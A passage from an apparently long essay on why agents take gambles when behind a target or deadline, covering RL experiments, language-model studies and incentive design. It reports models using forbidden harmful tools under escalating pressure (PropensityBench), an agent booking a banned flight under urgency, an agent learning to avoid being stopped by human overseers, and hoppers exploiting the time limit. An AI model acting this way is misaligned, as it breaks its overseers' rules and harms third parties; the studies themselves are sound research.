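An agent that is one slot from the exit with three steps left succeeds 95% of the time if it waits twice and then overtakes. If the agent cannot see how much time is left and must overtake with the same probability at each step, the best probability is about one half, which succeeds 90% of the time.

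Overtaking moves the car further per step on average than waiting does, so it isn't a gamble in the strict sense of accepting a worse average result in exchange for a wider spread of results. The agent resembles Carnehl and Schneider's entrepreneur, who turns to a risky idea because the reliable one would take too long. The experiment is good evidence that a learning agent can match its risk to its position and the time left, but it doesn't show an agent gambling in the strict sense.

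### Betting against a deadline

A more recent experiment comes closer to that. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (Taga, Oymak and Shekhar, 2026) trained an agent to carry out statistical tests by placing imaginary bets. The agent starts with $1 and bets on each new observation, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis being tested were true. If its wealth reaches $20, the statistician rejects the hypothesis. At fair odds, no betting strategy can turn $1 into $20 more than 5% of the time, so even a reckless agent can't push the rate of false rejections above 5%.

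Taga and colleagues added a deadline, such as 100 observations, and rewarded the agent with 1 point for reaching $20 in time and nothing otherwise. At each step, the agent could place the Kelly bet (the one that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run), half the Kelly bet, or the largest bet allowed.

One of their examples shows why a trailing agent should bet more. An agent with $1 has 20 bets left and wins each one 60% of the time. The Kelly bet multiplies its wealth by 1.2 after a win and by 0.8 after a loss, and reaches $20 less than 0.1% of the time. A much larger bet, which multiplies its wealth by 1.75 or 0.25, gets there about 13% of the time. But if the agent has ordinary luck, with 12 wins and 8 losses, and doesn't reach $20 along the way, the larger bet leaves it with about one cent, while the Kelly bet leaves it with $1.50. (The larger bet has the better average in dollars.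 It is a gamble only if one counts the percentage growth of wealth.)

For several cases with known odds, Taga and colleagues used backward induction to find the best of the three bets at every level of wealth and time. The best bet was half the Kelly amount for an agent ahead of schedule, the full Kelly amount for one on schedule, and the maximum for one behind schedule. When the false hypothesis was closer to the truth, and therefore harder to reject, the maximum bet was best over a wider range. In the hardest case, betting half the Kelly amount was never best.

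They then trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each available action, on 500,000 simulated tests without telling it the odds. Its most frequent choices formed the same three regions, with maximum bets when it was behind or had little time left. Within a test, it often bet heavily for a while after falling behind and usually returned to smaller bets once it caught up. It was also more cautious early on, when it had too few observations to judge the odds.

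This is the clearest of these demonstrations, because how much risk the agent took depended on both position and time, and its choices could be compared with an exact solution. But Taga and colleagues picked the three bets to suit the pattern they expected, although a version with nine bets performed about as well. They also gave the network both the time left and the distance to the threshold. The experiment shows that an agent with the right information learns the pattern from a pass-or-fail reward, but not how often agents would learn it in tasks that weren't designed to reveal it.

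### Racing drones

The evidence from drone racing is less clear. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) rewarded drones mainly for passing gates and finishing laps before an opponent. A gate was worth 10 points to the drone in front and 5 to the one behind. The drones learned to overtake and block each other, although the reward included no term for either. Once its opponent has crashed, a drone earns the leader's points at any speed but loses its future rewards if it crashes too, so this reward should make it more careful.

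Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, raced their drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. He completed all ten solo trials but, on average, only 53% of the course in five one-on-one races, often because he crashed while trying to catch up. The learned policies completed all five races, and Geles and colleagues report that the policies kept the same safety margins whether ahead or behind.

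The drones finished ahead of Schaepper in nearly every race, so these races offer little evidence of how they would fly when well behind a faster opponent. Some of their caution may also come from training against a varied group of opponents. In simulated four-drone races, policies trained alone for pure speed won most often but also crashed the most. Geles and colleagues acknowledge that the faster policies may be better if only first place counts.

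### Falls that come after the last point

Agents also learn reckless last moves in tasks that have no target. In the Last Moment task, the trap-jumping problem described earlier, an agent earns 1 point for jumping into the trap and then loses 1 point for each further step it spends there. A jump with ten steps left scores 1 − 9 = −8, while a jump on the last step scores 1. An agent with a clock can learn to wait for that step.

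The best-known case is the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) explains that it earns a bonus for staying upright and more for moving forward, minus a small penalty for effort, and that the episode ends if it falls over. A fall normally loses the hopper everything it would have earned afterwards. Suppose steady hopping earns 3 points a step, and a dive earns 6 extra points but ends in a fall. With 100 steps left, the fall loses the hopper 300 points, but if time runs out before it hits the ground, it loses nothing.

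Pardo and colleagues trained simulated hoppers in episodes of 300 steps. The hoppers with a clock learned to hop efficiently and then throw themselves forward just before the end, which the team calls a "photo finish". They would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

Neither agent is trying to reach a threshold, and neither gains from a wider spread of results. Every extra bit of forward movement is worth the same to the hopper. Diving raises its score for the same reason that jumping into the trap helps the other agent, because the harm comes after scoring has stopped. A hopper that has covered a long distance therefore has as much reason to dive as one that has had a poor run. Someone who saw only the poor runs might wrongly conclude that the hopper was diving to catch up.

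### Why the late switch needs a clock

A hopper without a clock can't tell being upright in mid-hop at step 50 from being upright in mid-hop at step 290. It has to respond the same way both times, so it can't learn to dive at the end without also diving near the start, when a fall loses more reward. In the Last Moment task, an agent without a clock does best by never jumping if the episode has three or more steps. Jumping at random would occasionally earn the point, but the early jumps would lose more than that on average.

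A missing clock also disrupts learning. The agent estimates how much reward it can still expect from each situation, and the correct estimate depends on the time left. Without a clock, it averages over all the times at which it has met that situation. Pardo and colleagues found that in a pole-balancing task, agents with a clock learned that the expected reward falls as time runs out, while agents without one learned a constant value. When they trained hoppers with neither a clock nor a discount on later rewards, learning became very unstable, and the hoppers ended up standing still to collect the bonus for staying upright.

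An agent that can't see the clock may still make mistakes because of the deadline. In a small grid task, episodes lasted three steps, the agent lost 1 point per move, and the two goals were worth 50 and 20 points. When there was too little time to reach the nearest goal, the agent without a clock headed for it anyway and lost points, while the agent with a clock stayed where it was.

An agent may still be able to tell the time when the clock is removed from its inputs. If every episode has the same length, it can count steps from the start, and it can also use anything that changes steadily, such as the distance travelled, as a clue. Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained agents to reproduce time intervals shown on a screen. An agent with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, developed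 an internal counter. An agent without this memory also learned the task, though less accurately, by moving its gaze along a fixed path and using the position of its gaze to track how much time had passed.

*Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on cooking tasks in which an oven's timer was hidden. Recurrent agents with enough memory learned to time the oven, while an agent without memory showed only limited ability to do so. Robots that learn by copying demonstrations can also learn to use elapsed time as a cue. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) found that in one task, elapsed time alone predicted with 89% accuracy how many repetitions a demonstrator had completed. Robots with a memory learned to rely on elapsed time, and overestimated their progress after a pause.

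None of these three studies gave the agent a reason to take risks at the end, so they show only that an agent could time a late switch without an explicit clock. The intervals were also short. The longest interval Deverett and colleagues tested was 100 frames, and Pednekar and colleagues' episodes lasted at most 200 steps. A deadline thousands of steps away might be much harder to track.

### Treating the time limit as an interruption

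Many time limits exist only for convenience. A designer who wants a robot to walk indefinitely may restart it every few hundred steps so it practises from many starting positions. If the training program records each restart as the end of the task, the agent learns to ignore what would have happened next. When an agent plans over a shorter period than its owner cares about, Jarne Ornia and colleagues count the mismatch itself as a source of misalignment.

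The remedy is to record the restart as an interruption and estimate the reward that would have followed. Reinforcement-learning programs already estimate future reward when they update their predictions, which researchers call *bootstrapping*. After receiving reward $r$ and reaching state $s'$, the program updates its prediction towards

$$\begin{cases} r & \text{if the task has really ended,}\\ r+\gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including when time runs out.}\end{cases}$$

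Here $\hat v(s')$ is the estimated future reward from the new state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is 0.99 if rewards lose 1% of their value for each step of delay. Pardo and colleagues call the method *partial-episode bootstrapping*.

In the Last Moment task, with a discount factor of 0.99, an endless penalty of 1 point per step is worth −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. Jumping on the last step before the interruption is then worth 1 − 0.99 × 100 = −98, compared with 0 for staying put, so the agent no longer has an incentive to jump. The hopper no longer has an incentive to dive either, because steady hopping at 3 points a step has an estimated future value of about 300, and a hopper about to hit the ground has almost none.

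The hopper experiments support this. Pardo and colleagues trained hoppers in episodes of only 200 steps and then let them run on. With partial-episode bootstrapping, the hopper learned to keep going for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. It did far better in these long runs than hoppers whose training treated the time limit as an end.

The method depends on accurate value estimates. An agent that had never spent time in the trap might still value it at zero and would then prefer to jump. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from varied positions so that the agent gains enough experience of each.

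This method is also wrong when the deadline is real. In Queue of Cars, an agent trained this way would learn to wait every time, because waiting always reaches the exit eventually. With one slot to go and one step left, it would succeed 50% of the time instead of 80%. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for training tasks, gives the example of a race over a set number of laps. The agent should plan for exactly that many laps if the program records the finish as a true end, but drive as though the race will continue if the program records it as an interruption.

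Current software can generally treat time limits differently from true ends. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that methods that learn from stored experience typically estimate future reward at time limits but not at true ends. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast training routines, handles the two cases separately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction the most consequential implementation detail. The designer still has to decide which kind of ending the task has.

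A wrong label can create other incentives too. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes training in which a human expert could stop the agent. When the program recorded each stop as a true end, the agent learned to avoid being stopped, and its success rate collapsed. The stops carried no penalty, but they cut off all later reward. The solution was to record each stop as an interruption and keep counting the estimated value of the next state.

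Developers of language models face a similar choice when an answer reaches the maximum length unfinished. They can penalize it or leave it out of the training update. *DAPO* (2025) warns that the usual penalty can punish sound reasoning just for being long, and tests leaving unfinished answers out. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that leaving them out helped when the limit was short, made almost no difference at 24,000 tokens (word fragments) and did worse than the penalty at 32,000. The models trained with the penalty also wrote more concisely, as expected if the length limit acts as a real deadline.

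Leaving out unfinished answers can also remove too much data. In a training run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), so many good answers reached the limit that most of the data was left out and the model stopped improving. Raising the limit solved the problem. Unlike partial-episode bootstrapping, neither penalizing unfinished answers nor leaving them out estimates what they would have earned if completed.

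## Testing language-model agents under deadlines, targets and rankings

A language-model agent usually learns its goal, deadline and limits from written instructions. Unlike the hopper, it has rarely practised the task thousands of times under the same scoring rule, so it must work out from the instructions that a gamble would help. Researchers can rewrite those instructions and repeat the task as often as they like, which makes a controlled test much easier to run on a language model than on a fund manager or a junco.

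### What a sound test would include

A good test needs only the silver coin ($1 for certain) and the gold coin (an even chance of winning or losing $10). The agent picks one coin each round and can keep playing while in debt, so there is no limit on its losses. It wins a prize if it reaches a target by the last round, and gets nothing otherwise. The experimenter varies how much the agent still needs and how many rounds remain. The table shows the agent's chance of success if it picks one coin or the other now and makes the best choices afterwards.

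| Still needed | Ten rounds left | One round left |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | silver 100%, gold 86% | silver 100%, gold 50% |
| $8 | silver 100%, gold 82% | silver 0%, gold 50% |

Gold is the better choice only for an agent that needs $8 with one round left. An agent that needs $8 with ten rounds left isn't behind in the sense used so far, because it can reach its target by picking only silver. If it picks gold anyway, it is ignoring how many rounds are left. An agent that picks gold when it needs only $1 more is ignoring how close it is to the target.

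The test also needs a control in which the agent keeps every dollar it gains and pays every dollar it loses. Silver is then better by $1 a round in all four positions, so an agent that still picks gold is not responding to the target.

The experimenter should place the agent in each position at random to avoid the sorting problem that Schwarz found in fund records. With a hundred runs per position, the experimenter could measure a share near one half to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to detect a switch from silver to gold but not a small change in the share. To test rankings, the experimenter can replace the target with a rival's score.

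None of the studies below includes all of these conditions, and most lack the control.

### The coin-game trial

In 2025, Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave five language models the original coin game, which starts with $1 and ends at bankruptcy. The best first choice is gold in a three-round game and silver in a ten-round game. The researchers described the rules in the prompt, asked for the choice that maximised expected returns, and told the model to take as much time computing as it needed.

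Three of the five models, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. All three chose gold when the game had three rounds and silver when it had ten. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which answer more directly, chose silver in both games. When the prompt for the three-round game instead asked for a fast, intuitive answer, the reasoning models switched to silver too.

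The printed answers help to explain this. With three rounds, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reported the correct averages for the two opening choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash counted the full $10 loss, although a player with $1 can lose only $1, and this error made Silver look better. Silver also looks better at a glance, so a model has to reason fairly well to find the gamble in this game. The fast answers are therefore more likely to reflect skipped arithmetic than a dislike of risk.

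The ten-round answers are weaker evidence. A model that picked silver by default would have given the same answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly, but its printed solution leaves out the truncated loss, which it had included with three rounds. Its ten-round equations would make silver the best choice in a game of any length, and they put silver $5.50 ahead of gold when the true difference is $1. The other two reasoning models gave only a short justification.

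Jarne Ornia and colleagues present the trial as qualitative and report one answer for each model and prompt. They varied the number of rounds but not the starting budget. A player who starts with $100 should choose silver in both games, and so should one who must pay all his debts. Testing either condition would have shown whether the limit on losses explained the choice of gold. The trial also had no target, so it can't show what a language model does when it is behind one.

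### Goals and loss chasing

A larger study, *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025), had models set their own targets. It ran two betting games with six language models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the small open model LLaMA-3.1-8B.

In the investment game, each round offered a safe exit and three gambles that all lost money on average. The riskiest and least risky gambles had the same average loss, so choosing between them showed the model's preference for more or less variable outcomes, separately from average loss. Some prompts asked the model to set itself a profit goal. Lee and colleagues ran 2,400 games under each of four prompts.

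| Result | Without a goal prompt | With a goal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Games ending in bankruptcy | about 19% | about 36% |
| Choices of the riskiest gamble | 26–32% | 38–42% |
| Games in which the model raised its target | 11–17% | 48–50% |

Telling a model to maximise its reward, without asking for a goal, did not clearly change how often it went bankrupt. The goal prompt made five of the six models choose the riskiest gamble more often. This result is the closest in this section to the behaviour the theory predicts, since a model with a profit goal starts below its target.

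But the experiment doesn't show that being behind was the cause. Each model chose its own target, so the experiment didn't control how far away it was. The games had no deadline and ended when the model stopped or went bankrupt. A goal also gives a model a reason to keep playing, and longer play in a losing game leads to more bankruptcies even if the model's preference for widely spread outcomes stays the same. And a model that keeps raising its target never gets ahead, so it is never in a position where it should play safe.

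The second game was a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so players lost 10% of each bet on average. The models started with $100. When every bet was $10, between 0% and 3% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. When the models chose bets between $5 and $100, between 5% and 72% did.

Lee and colleagues describe part of this as loss chasing. Models that chose their own bets increased the share of their balance at stake by an average of 58% after a loss and 28% after a win. With fixed bets, the share rose by 10% after a loss, but only because $10 is a larger share of a smaller balance. These averages count any fall as zero, so a model that varied its bets at random would also appear to raise them after both wins and losses.

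An experiment with LLaMA-3.1-8B gives better evidence that the choice after a loss matters. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games when the stake was fixed at $70, 5% when it picked a stake once and had to keep it, and 85% when it could pick a new stake every round. With a fixed stake, it usually stopped at its first loss. In a similar comparison, though, the model placed a bet in only 56 of its 100 fixed-stake games, so part of the gap comes from games in which it never bet.

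A model sensibly pursuing a target would have made a few large bets, which is the best way to reach a goal in a losing game, as with bold play in the casino. A player who wants to turn $100 into $200 on this machine has about a 45% chance if he always bets everything he has, or just enough to reach $200 if that is less. With $10 bets, his chance is about 25%. GPT-4o-mini bet more like the second player, averaging $15 to $20 a bet over 17 to 20 rounds when it could bet up to $70. Betting like this loses money without giving the model a good chance of reaching any ambitious goal, so it looks more like a bad habit than a rational response to a target.

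Lee and colleagues also found that explicitly telling models to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between fixed and freely chosen bets in every model they tested with that instruction. The instruction comes closest to the control in which every dollar counts. The narrower gap suggests that the behaviour came partly from how the models interpreted the task.

### Deadlines with a forbidden shortcut

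Two studies put agents under time pressure and recorded whether they broke a safety rule. Breaking a rule is a gamble only if the result is uncertain, and in these studies the forbidden action was often the only one that could work.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 979 simulated workplace scenarios in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. In each scenario, the agent has a safe tool and a harmful one, both of which are supposed to complete its task. The instructions forbid using the harmful tool and describe the harm it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the system, not its own request, is at fault.

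The agent then receives up to 12 messages of increasing urgency. In the time-pressure sequence, the deadline goes from more than six months away to less than an hour away, while the threatened losses grow and the messages come from increasingly senior people. Other sequences use money, a shortage of resources, threats to replace the agent, offers of power or hints that nobody is watching.

Without any pressure messages, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios on average. Over the full sequence of pressure messages, the average was 46.9%, ranging from 10.5% for o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked directly, the models identified the tool as forbidden more than 99% of the time.

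Part of the rise could come from models having more chances to use the forbidden tool, since the unpressured figure covers one stage of the simulation and the full sequence covers up to 13. A model with a constant 5% chance of using the tool at each stage would use it in 49% of full 13-stage runs. Extra chances don't fully explain the rise for at least one model. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 3.7% to 77.8%, while a constant 3.7% chance per stage would have produced about 39%.

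There is little sign that how close the deadline was made the decisive difference. In runs where a model used the forbidden tool, it did so at an average pressure level of 2.5 out of 12, long before the most urgent messages. All six kinds of pressure had an effect, including those without a deadline. The tool's name could matter more than the pressure. Pressure raised o4-mini's rate from 7.8% to 15.8%, but giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name raised it to 59.3%, even though the description and the warning stayed the same.

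Unlike the test design, the study has no agent that is ahead and no safe option that works. Using the forbidden tool guarantees success, and an agent that refuses to use it will fail. This resembles the trap-jumping problem more than the hockey team's, because the harm falls on somebody else and isn't counted in the measure of success. Not every agent treated failure as unacceptable. The models could declare a task impossible to complete safely, and GPT-4o did so at about half of the pressure levels it faced.

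In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) tested agents on tasks such as trip planning, web browsing and a medical scenario. In one task, a user has to be in Tokyo by 9:00 and a rule forbids air travel. The agent searches the rail timetable and finds that the fastest train arrives five hours late. It then books a flight, reasoning that the urgency justifies an exception. In the same situation without the urgent wording, the agent refuses and explains that no permitted route is available.

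Jiang and Tang measured the share of applicable rules that the agent kept, averaged over its steps, and how often it succeeded. They counted a run as a success even if the agent had broken rules on the way, and for impossible tasks they also counted a well-explained refusal as a success.

| Model | Rules kept, low → high pressure | Success, low → high pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% → 55% | 61% → 69% |
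| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% → 47% | 66% → 59% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43% → 40% | 48% → 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46% → 33% | 12% → 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43% → 32% | 13% → 9% |

Every model followed fewer rules under high pressure. Jiang and Tang interpret this as a strategic trade of safety for success, and GPT-4o's results fit that interpretation. But the other four models gained little from breaking more rules, since their success either barely changed or fell. Jiang and Tang also think the smallest model was mainly forgetting its rules. In an earlier part of their study, agents broke more rules when the task ran beyond 50 steps, even without added urgency.

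To test whether the urgent wording mattered, Jiang and Tang hid the urgent messages and failed attempts from the part of the agent that made the plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro then kept 56% of the rules under high pressure instead of 47%, while GPT-4o improved by less than two percentage points. The wording therefore seems to explain some of the effect, and more of it in Gemini than in GPT-4o. Jiang and Tang suggest that real stakes would make the problem worse. They may be right, but their experiment couldn't test this because its stakes existed only in the text.

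### A race between simulated companies

Rankings need a separate test because an agent has to respond to a rival as well as to a target. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), language models played companies racing to develop AI. In each round, every company secretly chooses Safe, which moves it forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moves it forward 1.5 steps. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from then on has a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company in front at the end wins 100 points.

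The winner may also suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. In the riskiest version, the chance of a setback is 90% times the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe. A company that finishes behind keeps its smaller earnings from each round and faces no setback.

These rules give the leader and the follower different incentives. Suppose a two-company race ends after nine rounds, and the leader chose Unsafe in four of the first eight. Choosing Unsafe again in the ninth would earn the leader only 1.4 extra points for the round. It would also raise the chance of a setback from 40% to 50%, and that added risk would lower the leader's score by more than 10 points on average. A leader with a comfortable margin should choose Safe. A company too far behind to win would gain the same 1.4 points and risk nothing, so it should choose Unsafe.

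This is the familiar pattern of leaders being cautious and followers going fast. However, choosing Unsafe guarantees a better result for a follower who has no hope of winning, so it isn't strictly a gamble. The end of the race is also hidden, and the chance of stopping is the same after every round from the fifth onwards, so the experiment can be used to compare leaders with followers but not early play with late play.

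Pham and colleagues found no common strategy across seven model versions. Even models that chose Unsafe at similar overall rates responded differently to being ahead or behind. In races with three to five companies, the link between a company's rank and its choices depended on the model and the personality its prompt assigned. These results suggest that falling behind in a ranking does not reliably make language models reckless.

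Some of the variety may come from confusion. Before interpreting the races, Pham and colleagues asked the models 41 short questions about the rules, the current state and the payoffs. Models could recite the rules correctly and still lose track of the state or miscalculate the expected payoff. Giving them the correct arithmetic changed their later choices, and so did relabeling the two actions without changing the game. A test with coins should therefore ask each model how much it needs and how many rounds remain, and should swap the labels between runs. Otherwise researchers could mistake a model's error about its position for a preference about risk.

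### Agents that do not know they are behind

An agent has a reason to gamble only if it realises that its present course will fail. In the coin test the agent would learn this from the prompt, but in ordinary work it has to judge for itself and may be wrong.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Instant, on a box-pushing puzzle, questions that required searching for information, repairs to real software and the management of a simulated warehouse. The researchers first let each agent finish its task without a limit. They then replayed the run to the same model one step at a time and asked how much more it would need to spend. The model could give a range or say that it could not finish the task within the budget.

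On runs that ended in failure, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. On all four tasks, all five models more often underestimated than overestimated how much more budget they would need, and the weaker models tended to be more optimistic.

An agent this optimistic about its position will keep to its usual approach when, according to the theory, it should already be taking risks. This is a good reason to doubt that gambling is widespread among today's agents. It also means an agent may discover that it is behind only when few moves are left, when a long shot is most likely to be its best remaining choice.

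The study measured predictions, not behaviour. The models answered questions about runs that had no limit, so the results don't show what an agent would do if it saw a real budget running out. The results also varied by task. In the warehouse task, where models had to say whether a stated goal was still achievable, they were moderately good at spotting hopeless cases, scoring 56% to 63% on a measure that accounts for both missed failures and false alarms. On the search questions, three of the five models scored zero.

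This optimism may not be permanent. With examples to learn from, a small model improved from 25.5% to about 90% at judging whether the puzzle could still be solved within the budget. Developers have good reason to train this skill, since an agent that recognises a hopeless task can stop and save money. But the same skill would let an agent scored on a target recognise when a gamble had become worthwhile.

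### Why trading contests cannot settle the question

Public contests seem to offer a more realistic test. In Alpha Arena, which the company Nof1 launched in October 2025, six language models each received $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrency contracts, and anyone could follow the standings. Models that were losing could borrow to make larger bets.

It still couldn't show whether falling behind makes a model gamble. Each model traded one account through one stretch of the market, so its rank, the date and the state of the market all changed together. If the model in last place holds the riskiest positions, it may be last because of them, which is the sorting problem again.

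Nobody can tell afterwards whether a particular trade had a lower expected return than holding cash, because a large losing bet may have been a reasonable one that went wrong. A model can respond to a ranking or a closing date only if its prompts include them. If it sees only prices and its own balance, being in fifth place with two days left can't affect its trades.

The small number of traders adds to the problem. Suppose that each of the six is equally likely to raise or lower its risk near the end, independently of the others and for reasons unrelated to its rank. All three trailing models would then raise their risk while all three leaders lowered theirs in one contest out of 64. A partial match to this pattern would be very weak evidence. The models are also not independent in practice, because one burst of volatility can change the risk of every account at once.

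A researcher could run a much better experiment with recorded prices by starting hundreds of copies of the same model on the same day of the same market. The researcher would randomly assign each copy a balance, a rank and a number of days remaining, then score half the copies on finishing first and half on every dollar gained or lost. If only the copies scored on finishing first made larger bets, and only when they ranked low with little time left, the scoring rule would be the likely cause.

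## Changing the scoring rule or limiting the last moves

If every point gained or lost counts equally, an agent has no incentive to take a gamble that is worse on average. But the principal, the person the agent works for, may care about something other than the total, such as winning the game or avoiding a disaster. Every remedy therefore has a drawback, and most address only one of the three causes: a target, a limit on the agent's losses, or harm that occurs after scoring ends.

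### Paying for points as well as success

This remedy is for agents with a target. Take the earlier agent that has one move left and needs 10 points. Its safe move averages 4 points and succeeds 0.13% of the time. Its gamble averages 0 points and succeeds 15.9% of the time. Suppose the principal counts success as 1, adds $w$ for each point gained and deducts $w$ for each point lost. The safe move is then worth $0.0013+4w$ and the gamble 0.1587, so the safe move is better if

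$$w>\frac{0.1587-0.0013}{4-0}\approx 0.039,$$

or about 1/25 of the value of success.

The payment needed is highest, at about 1/21, when the agent needs 8 points. A payment of 1/20 would therefore stop this gamble at every score, but it would not stop a gamble that loses less. If the gamble averaged 3 points instead of 0, an agent that needed 10 would keep choosing it until a point was worth about a quarter as much as success. If the gamble had the same average as the safe move, no payment per point would deter the agent. This is a problem mainly for a principal who fears large losses, because the average result would be the same.

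An agent scored on points gives up the wins it would have gotten from the long shot. In 1,000 positions like this one, it wins about once instead of 159 times and collects about 4,000 more points. The trade is good only if the principal really values a point at more than 1/25 of a win.

The reward for each point also changes what an agent does when it is ahead. Suppose the agent needs 0 points and can replace its safe move with one that averages 8 points and has a standard deviation of 6. Its chance of success would fall from 97.7% to 90.9%, a loss of 0.068. At 1/20 per point, the four extra points are worth 0.2, so the agent should accept the extra risk, much as the Go program KataGo accepts a slightly riskier game for a better score.

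The deduction for lost points is essential. If the principal rewarded gains but deducted nothing for a total below zero, the agent would be rewarded for 3.99 points on average if it gambled and 4.02 if it played safe. It would then choose the safe move only if a point were worth more than five times as much as success.

### Why a larger penalty may do nothing

A principal can't further discourage an outcome by raising its penalty above what the agent has left to lose. For example, when the AI assistant has one reply left and the user's satisfaction is 10, the very detailed answer's rare loss of 100 counts as only 10, and so would a loss of 1,000.

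Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the principal should reward other outcomes instead. They prove that this can rule out an unwanted outcome if another action shares no possible results with the one that risks it. Asking the user for more detail meets this condition because it always produces a neutral reaction, which the very detailed answer never does. The very detailed answer is worth 9 to the assistant and the request 1, so a bonus of more than 8 for a neutral reaction makes the request the better choice.

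The same method works badly for the moderate answer, which is best for the user on average. The very detailed answer satisfies the user slightly more often than the moderate one (95% against 90%), so a bonus for satisfied users would make the very detailed answer even more attractive.

Without the option of asking for detail, the principal could still technically prevent the worst outcome, although Jarne Ornia and colleagues write that it could not. Only the moderate answer can leave the user mildly dissatisfied, so the principal could give the assistant more than 20 points for that reaction, turning the loss of 20 into a gain. The assistant would then choose the moderate answer, but it would also gain points when it disappointed people.

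Even the bonus for a neutral reaction causes a problem when satisfaction is high. The moderate answer is then the right choice and is worth 7, but if the bonus still applies, the assistant will keep asking questions and never answer. The principal therefore has to know how much the agent can still lose and withdraw the bonus once that amount is large enough. Alternatively, the principal can give the agent more to lose. In the last round of the coin game, for example, the player stops preferring the gold coin once he has $8 of his own.

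### Making losses count as much as gains

Investment advisers who are paid a share of profits but bear no share of losses have a reason to speculate with their clients' money. A 1940 US Senate report, quoted in a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) notice, called such fees "heads I win, tails you lose" arrangements. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 generally banned them.

In 1970, Congress extended the ban to mutual funds, some of which had been paying their advisers a bonus for good results without a comparable penalty for bad ones. It made an exception for the *fulcrum fee*. According to the SEC (1972), the adviser earns a base fee when the fund matches a suitable index, and the fee must rise or fall in proportion to how far the fund beats or trails that index.

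Suppose an adviser earns $10 million for matching the index and takes a fair bet that will leave the fund five percentage points above or below it. With a one-sided bonus of $1 million for each point above the index, the adviser earns either $15 million or $10 million, an average of $12.5 million. With a fulcrum fee, which also deducts $1 million for each point below the index, the adviser earns either $15 million or $5 million. The average is still $10 million, so the adviser gains nothing by betting.

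A symmetric fee can still reward gambling by an adviser who is far behind if the contract caps the adjustment. Suppose the cap is $5 million in each direction and the fund is eight points behind. If the adviser takes a fair bet of six points and wins, the deduction shrinks from $5 million to $2 million. If the bet fails, the deduction stays at $5 million.

The law also exempts wealthier clients. The SEC's *Performance-Based Investment Advisory Fees* (2026) explains that advisers may charge them a share of the profits because the SEC considers them financially experienced and able to bear the risk. Since 2021, a client has qualified with $1.1 million under the adviser's management or a net worth of $2.2 million. In March 2026, the SEC announced that it intended to raise these thresholds to $1.4 million and $2.7 million.

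A larger gap is that these rules cover the adviser, usually a company, but not the employee who picks the shares. Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan, in *Mutual Fund Risk-Shifting and Management Contracts*, cite research in which more than 79% of fund managers could earn a bonus for beating a benchmark, typically with no penalty for falling short. The bonus could reach three times basic salary.

Such a bonus creates a different incentive from a target. Let $d$ be the manager's expected lead over the benchmark and $s$ the standard deviation of the final gap. If the gap is normally distributed and the bonus is proportional to any positive gap, the average gap that earns a bonus is

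$$d\,\Phi\left(\frac{d}{s}\right)+s\,\varphi\left(\frac{d}{s}\right).$$

Raising $s$ by one point adds $\varphi(d/s)$ to this average, which is about 0.40 points for a manager level with the benchmark and 0.05 for one two standard deviations ahead or behind. A manager who is well ahead has little reason to gamble but, unlike an agent with a target, gains nothing by cutting risk.

Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan studied 3,265 US share funds from 2000 to 2013. Managers whose mid-year results were close to their benchmark increased their risk most. The effect was strongest in funds that clearly stated the benchmark used to set the manager's pay, and absent in funds that paid no performance bonus. It also disappeared when the researchers assigned benchmarks at random. They estimate that risk shifting linked to performance-bonus contracts cost investors about $26 billion a year.

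This is good evidence that the manager's own contract matters, but it isn't proof, because funds choose how to pay their managers. Although the researchers compared funds with similar observable characteristics, the funds that offer bonuses may also hire bolder people.

Managers who had more of their own money in the fund shifted risk less, so making managers share the losses seems to help. A contract that punishes losses as much as it rewards gains may be harder to introduce, since an employer can't recover a large loss from an employee's salary. Some economists also argue that one-sided bonuses are worth having because managers put in too little effort under such a contract.

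### Giving credit for "I don't know"

Right-or-wrong grading rewards language models for guessing, because "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues found this kind of grading in nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$. A model with probability $p$ of being correct should answer only if

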